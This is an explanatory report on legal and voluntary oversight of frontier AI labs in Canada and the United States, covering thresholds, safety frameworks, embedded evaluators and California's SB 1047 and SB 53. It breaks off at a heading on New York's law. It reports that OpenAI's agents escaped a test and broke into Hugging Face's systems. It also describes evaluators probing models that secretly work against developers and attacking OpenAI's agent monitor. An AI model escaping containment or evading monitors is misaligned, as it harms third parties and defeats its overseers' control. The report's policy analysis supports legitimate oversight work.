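# Oversight of frontier AI labs in Canada and the United States: the options and what legislators have done

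## Frontier AI labs and who can make rules for them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Oversight is any way outsiders learn what a lab is building and hold it to account, including public promises, duties to publish and report, audits, tests before release, and lawsuits after harm. Canada and the United States deal with largely the same companies but have different powers over them. California and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier labs. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and Canada's Parliament is still studying a bill that would cover AI chatbots.

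### The labs and where they sit

*What is California's AI safety law?*, a Brookings guide, estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Elon Musk's xAI also belongs in this group. All are based in the United States except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Alphabet, Google's Californian parent. American developers accounted for over half of the large models in the September 2025 edition of *Data on AI Models*, a public record kept by the research group Epoch AI, and Chinese developers for a quarter.

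A government can enforce its orders most easily where a company keeps its executives, engineers, computers and money. An American regulator with the right statute can demand a lab's internal test records and go to a nearby court if the lab refuses. A Canadian regulator would often be asking for records held in another country, and would rely mainly on the company's wish to keep its Canadian customers. Canada is chiefly a market for most of these labs, but it can still legislate, since a law can apply to the sale of a product as well as to its manufacture. New York's statute, for instance, covers frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, wherever the developer has its offices.

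Canada's largest domestic developer is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses and governments. In October 2026 the federal government announced that it would take a C$1.6 billion stake in a financing round that values the company at nearly C$36 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Cohere was also close to completing a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha. The federal government will therefore own part of the large lab over which it has the most legal control, a potential conflict of interest because it also writes the rules.

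### The two thresholds

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before training starts. Several have chosen computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California statute that makes labs publish safety plans, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. At 10^15 operations per second, one processor would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 working together would take less than two weeks. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, and a company becomes a frontier developer once it begins a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

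A 2023 US executive order and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, both used the threshold of 10^26 operations before the statute did. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* included no model that had reached it as of October 2024. xAI's Grok-3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which puts xAI above the threshold. The French company Mistral was below it with Mistral Large 2, at about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly a fifth of the threshold. That list dates from mid-2025, so it shows how the test applies but does not settle Mistral's position today. The Brookings guide states that no current model meets the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the Grok-3 estimate.

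Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds the compute threshold. Epoch estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but it calls the figure speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which straddles the threshold. When Epoch infers training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator without access to company records would face the same difficulty.

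The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above US$500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind is well above the threshold because all of Alphabet's revenue counts. Cohere appears to be below it. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* relays a CNBC report of US$240 million in annual recurring revenue for 2025. Recurring revenue is the yearly value of running contracts, not the gross revenue that the statute counts, but US$240 million is far enough below the threshold for the comparison to hold.

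Cohere's revenue may not stay below the law's threshold for long. Cohere (2026) reported that its recurring revenue had grown 165 per cent in the year to the third quarter. Growth at that rate from US$240 million would give about US$640 million by the end of 2026, though the revenue booked over the whole year would be lower. To come under the law, the company would also have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Epoch's mid-2025 list of models above a tenth of that figure includes none of Cohere's.

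New York adopted the same pair of tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original act defined a large developer by compute and that a 2026 amendment substituted the revenue test. The change will matter more as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, many companies will soon meet the compute test, and revenue will mostly determine which of them count as large developers. A small company, or one with more efficient methods, could also build something dangerous while staying below both thresholds. California's legislature acknowledged this risk in its act's findings, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting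 by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### Who can act in the United States

Congress has the widest power. The Constitution allows it to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, which easily covers a model trained in one state and sold in all fifty. A valid federal statute also overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Congress had still not passed comprehensive legislation as of December 2, and that a proposed Frontier AI Act would preempt state law for three years.

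The president directs federal agencies and decides, within the law, what the government buys, but he cannot create new duties for private companies on his own. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

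Agencies need a statute that gives them power to regulate AI labs. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue an AI company for deceiving consumers because Congress long ago gave it power over deceptive practices in general. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, has no comparable power and works by agreement with the developers. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI takes a larger legal risk than before.

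States have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, so they need no specific grant of authority from the Constitution. The Tenth Amendment reserves to them the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Courts can still strike down state laws that conflict with federal law, discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, or compel speech in breach of the First Amendment. Courts also make law themselves, mainly through negligence and product liability cases, but only when somebody sues.

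### Who can act in Canada

The Constitution Act, 1867 lists the powers of Parliament and the provinces. Section 91 gives Parliament power over criminal law and over trade and commerce, plus a residual power to legislate for the "peace, order, and good government" of the country. Section 92 gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers contracts, consumer protection, most employment law and most claims for injury. Subjects not listed formally fall to Parliament in Canada and to the states in the US, but Canadian courts have read "property and civil rights" broadly and the federal residual power cautiously.

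Parliament could defend a frontier AI statute under its criminal law power, its trade and commerce power, or its residual power. Under the criminal law power, the statute would prohibit dangerous conduct and attach a penalty. Under the trade and commerce power, it would have to regulate the economy as a whole. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a federal securities act under this power because it reached into the day-to-day regulation of a trade, but in 2018 the court accepted a narrower draft confined to risks to the whole financial system. In 2021 the court upheld national minimum carbon prices under the residual power as a matter of national concern. By analogy, a federal law limited to catastrophic risks from frontier models would be easier to defend than a federal code for everyday AI services, which provinces could claim as their jurisdiction.

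Cabinet can make regulations when an act of Parliament authorizes it to. The provinces can legislate in their own fields, but if a provincial law conflicts with a valid federal one, the federal law prevails. Canadian courts apply that rule more sparingly than American courts apply preemption, and Parliament does not exclude the provinces from a field merely by legislating in it. Courts can also strike down laws that breach the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, including its guarantee of free expression.

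### How a bill becomes law

In the U.S. Congress, a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill and the chamber sends it to a committee, where most bills stop. A committee that takes up a bill may hold hearings, then amends the text in a session called markup and reports it to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass identical wording. In the Senate, ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of 100 votes, so a simple majority is seldom enough. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027.

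State bills follow much the same path, except that they go to a governor at the end, and they can move quickly. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that SB 53 was introduced on January 7, 2025 and became law on September 29. New York took longer. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes that lawmakers then had to pass as a separate bill. She signed that bill on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

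A Canadian federal bill has three readings in each chamber. First reading introduces it, and second reading is the debate and vote on its principle. A committee then hears witnesses and amends the text, the House considers the amended version at report stage, and third reading is the final vote. Once the Senate has agreed to the same text, the governor general gives royal assent. Bill C-34, the digital safety bill that would place duties on chatbot companies, had its first reading on June 10, 2026, according to Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). Nearly six months later, on December 1, it was before the House heritage committee, and after appearing there the minister told reporters that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. The bill still had to go through report stage, third reading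 and the whole Senate process, and it would lapse if an election were called before it finished them.

In both countries, a law may take effect some time after it passes. A Canadian act may let cabinet choose the day it comes into force. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has been law for months but does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

### Five kinds of document

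News reports often describe quite different documents as new AI rules. Their legal weight varies a great deal.

| Document | Who makes it | Can it bind a private lab? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, with the signature of a president or governor, or royal assent | Yes | The legislature, or a court that finds it invalid |
| Regulation | Cabinet or an agency, under a power in a statute | Yes, within that power | Its maker, the legislature or a court |
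| Executive order | A US president or state governor | Only where a statute or the constitution already gives the power | Any successor, at once; also a court |
| Discussion draft | A legislator or department seeking comments | No | Its sponsor, by dropping it |
| Strategy document | A government | No | The same government or the next |

The choice between statute and regulation matters a good deal in Canada at present. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticized Bill C-34 for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) also reported one MP's defence that settling them all would have produced a bill of 1,500 pages. Regulations are easier to revise when technology changes, but relying on them means members vote without knowing much of what they are enacting. In November it was still undecided which platforms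 beyond the big social media sites the bill would cover, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

A strategy is weaker still, because a government cannot fine a lab for ignoring one. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 announced a C$500 million fund for technology companies, and a government needs no new AI law to spend money that Parliament has approved.

### Five questions for any measure

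How much oversight any document provides depends on whom it binds, what they must do, who checks that they do it, what happens if they don't, and whether it is in force.

In a hypothetical example, a state enacts a law requiring every large frontier developer to test each new frontier model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and publish the results before release. The attorney general may seek a penalty of up to US$1 million for each violation. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

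The law applies to companies above both thresholds, so it covers Google but, on the figures above, not Cohere. Covered companies must test their models and publish the results, but they need not pass the test, and a lab that publishes an alarming result may release the model the next day. A lab that keeps a model for its own engineers has no obligations under the law, because the duty begins with release. The attorney general can sue but has no power under this law to inspect, and would probably learn of a false result only from an employee or an outside researcher. The maximum penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, so for the largest labs any deterrent would come mostly from publicity. As of December 2026, the law has been enacted but is not yet in force, so it does not cover a model released this month.

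A single statute can also apply a duty and the penalties for breaching it to different groups of developers. Under the RAISE Act, in the amending text that the New York State Senate published, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, but the clause that allows the attorney general to seek penalties for a failure to report refers only to large frontier developers.

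## Voluntary safety commitments and how well they are kept

Before any legislature in Canada or the United States passed a law aimed at frontier labs, governments relied on voluntary commitments, which still cover much that the statutes leave out. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no regulator or court has the job of enforcing as such. A lab that breaks one risks bad publicity, losing staff and perhaps a harsher law later, but it pays no fine for the breach itself.

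A voluntary promise can still have legal effect if it misleads people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue over deceptive claims, and investors can sue over false statements that mattered to their decision to buy shares. Canada's Competition Act prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading claims to promote their business. Much depends on the wording. A company that sincerely says it intends to test its models and later changes its mind has probably not deceived anyone. A court may dismiss "we take safety seriously" as sales talk, but a statement that staff watch every test around the clock is a factual claim that evidence can disprove.

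California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape after assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. The state is seeking US$2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, and no court has yet ruled on the claims, according to International Business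 Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

Officials can also get promises from a company in exchange for something it needs. State attorneys general secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments make OpenAI's nonprofit parent answerable for the Hugging Face attack. A legislature can go further and require a company to follow its published safety plan, as California's SB 53 does.

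### The promises labs have made to governments

Frontier labs have signed four main sets of promises that matter for Canada and the United States.

| Promises | Who signed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023; Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | No designated body |
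| Canada's voluntary code, September 2023 | BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus among the first; none of the largest American labs at the launch | No designated body |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu | No designated body |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An evaluator and a board committee that each company picks for itself |

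The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models before major releases (red-teaming), looking in particular at biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by limiting access to staff who need it and running a program to detect insider threats. They would pay outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two promises, to study risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, are so broad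 that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them.

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a lab slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that were not covered. The September version instead compared new models with the company's own best model. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action", and the companies said they would keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI did not end the commitments.

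Canada's code, from the same month, was also meant to fill a gap until Parliament passed a law, which it has not done. It covers companies that build advanced generative AI systems, which it calls developers, and companies that put them into operation, which it calls managers. Developers promise to assess risks, test their systems against attack, describe the types of data they trained on, and offer a free method for detecting content their systems produce. For systems open to the public, they also promise outside audits before release. Managers promise to monitor the systems they run for harmful uses. The largest American labs, whose chatbots most Canadians use, did not sign the code at its launch.

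The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, contain the strongest promise of the four. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then.

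President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and has four parts. Each company will run internal controls on its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board will receive both sets of reports and make sure that the problems are fixed.

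Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as the company signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed voluntary commitments in 2023, are not on the list. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one tests far less thoroughly than the other.

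Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the Accord, the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Gizmodo. The force is to coordinate federal policy and, within 120 days (by early February 2027), report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. Neither task includes checking whether the six companies comply with the Accord.

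### How a company safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's written plan for measuring a model's dangerous capabilities and for what it will do when they reach set thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

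The company then tests for the capability, usually by setting the model tasks in a controlled environment and comparing the results with the threshold. This is the weakest step, because the threshold describes what a model could do in the world, and laboratory results may not show that. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Labs therefore sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they cannot rule out that it has.

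Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some limit misuse by customers, for example by filtering out requests for help with an attack or restricting who may use the model. Others protect the weights from theft. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach the High level, and also during development for those that reach the Critical level. The company's own leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can amend the framework.

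### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those used in biology laboratories, and Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

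A policy rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026 removed Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Frontier labs often release comparable models within months of each other, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. Deciding whether it does also requires a judgment about rivals' unreleased work that outsiders cannot check.

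In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes roadmaps for its safety work and periodic reports on the risks from its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the part of the February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research itself, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic relied on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would accelerate substantially before AI took it over completely. Readers learned more from this exchange than they would have from a promise to pause, but a poor review does not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

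OpenAI has loosened its framework as well. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI first applied version 2 that month, to two models that can search the web and run code while they reason.

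In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules and had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. On September 1 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The framework led to these restrictions even though no law required them. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a framework that mainly checks models at release does little about dangers that arise before then.

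### The case for flexible promises, and the reply

Labs and their supporters say that rules for such a young science should be easy to change. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argues that regulators who act early may write bad rules, while research thorough enough to support good ones could take decades. He proposes that companies treat safety rules as they treat products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and revising it. The first frameworks would be vague and poorly justified, so he asks critics to judge them by how often companies revise them and whether the open questions get resolved.

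Critics reply that a company free to improve a promise is also free to weaken it, and will be most tempted to do so when keeping it starts to cost money. The two revisions above support them. Karnofsky's argument justifies changes that follow from learning more about the danger, but Anthropic's new condition for pausing and OpenAI's clause on rivals both depend on what competitors do. A company may be right that stopping alone would let a less careful competitor take the lead. That is a reason for a rule that binds all the companies, which no single company can impose.

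The labs partly accept this. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national safety rules. The Accord's signatories also acknowledged that turning its steps into law may make sense. Promises can serve as a trial run for legislation if somebody records which ones companies kept.

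### Checking the promises against the record

The most detailed attempt to measure how well companies have kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

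The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67 per cent and Cohere scored 43. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45. The first group may have scored higher more because the promises suited its business than because it was more diligent, since some later signatories develop few models of their own.

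Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none earned full marks. The paper gives the average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, and the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps companies market them.

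These scores measure disclosure, which is not the same as compliance. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, though it may have good reason not to, since the details could help a thief. Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-made content was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even where the company did something else that undercut it. The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it does not compare the signatories with companies that never signed or with what the signatories would have done anyway.

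The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked companies about outside testing. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private groups that had tested its models. Another company said it preferred not to name the organizations it had used, an answer outsiders cannot check. In a July 2025 scorecard that drew on this survey, a panel of experts graded seven companies, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Such grades capture more than yes-or-no indicators can, but they depend heavily on who sits on the panel. The survey and scorecard also predate the Accord and the incidents of 2026.

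Outsiders cannot verify whether companies keep some of their voluntary commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, said after leaving that the company had broken the pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety" covers far more than the original research program did, and no outsider had access to the accounts needed to settle the dispute.

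### Evaluators inside the labs

The pledges of September 2026 were meant to give outsiders that kind of access. Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a lab for weeks or months, with access like an employee's, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before its release. They can follow a model through training, question staff and look into decisions that never appear in a published report.

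Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, comes closer to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content.

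Anthropic gives other evaluators less than it gives METR. It is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

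OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16, the day California sued it, and linked them to its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.
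- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messaging system, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.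 Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI supports part of the criticism in its own announcement, where it acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. In the weeks before, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that.

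Even with limited access, outside reviewers have found problems that a company might not have found alone. METR says that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. On October 20 and November 5, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

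## Laws that make labs publish their safety plans

California and New York have turned part of the labs' voluntary practice into law. Under both laws, a large frontier developer still writes its own safety framework and chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but it must publish the framework, follow it and not mislead people about it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Each grew out of a stricter proposal that would have limited which models a lab could release.

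### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than US$100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way "to promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted from the bill in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). The Hill reported that the bill would also have required safety tests before release. A developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which broadly meant mass casualties or at least US$500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued over harm that followed from a violation.

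Legislators had softened the bill before it reached the governor. An earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division to enforce the rules, but lawmakers replaced it with a Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to the website California Compute. The Assembly passed an amended version in August by about three to one, and the Senate then agreed to it by a similar margin.

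Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large system doing routine work would face the same rules as one making critical decisions.

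Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than US$500 million in revenue, a narrower group than SB 1047 covered, so his point about small models cannot fully explain why he rejected SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The clearer difference is that SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information and follow their own plans.

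### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on how California should govern frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, heavily emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to rewrite SB 53 with the same emphasis. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53 as enacted.

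SB 53 kept the compute threshold, the written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a proposal for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the special board and the annual audits. A lab must describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 addresses independent audits.

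Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. At that stage the bill did not specify the size of the penalty. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists 59 Assembly votes in favour, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. That is close to the final Senate margin for SB 1047, which suggests that the governor's position had changed more than the legislature's.

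### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The two statutes share a definition, and most of their duties depend on it. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

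- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

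These limits exclude much of what people complain about in AI products. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations, the deaths would apparently not count, because no single incident killed more than 50 people. The definition also excludes discrimination, invasion of privacy and the gradual loss of jobs. It does cover dangers that arise before release, because it refers to the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment.

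### What labs must publish

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choosing safeguards, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased model weights and deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

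Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, explain how far outside evaluators took part, and list the other steps it took under its framework. It can include this information in the system card, the technical document that labs already publish with major models.

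Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public will not normally see these summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

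SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

### How New York's law differs

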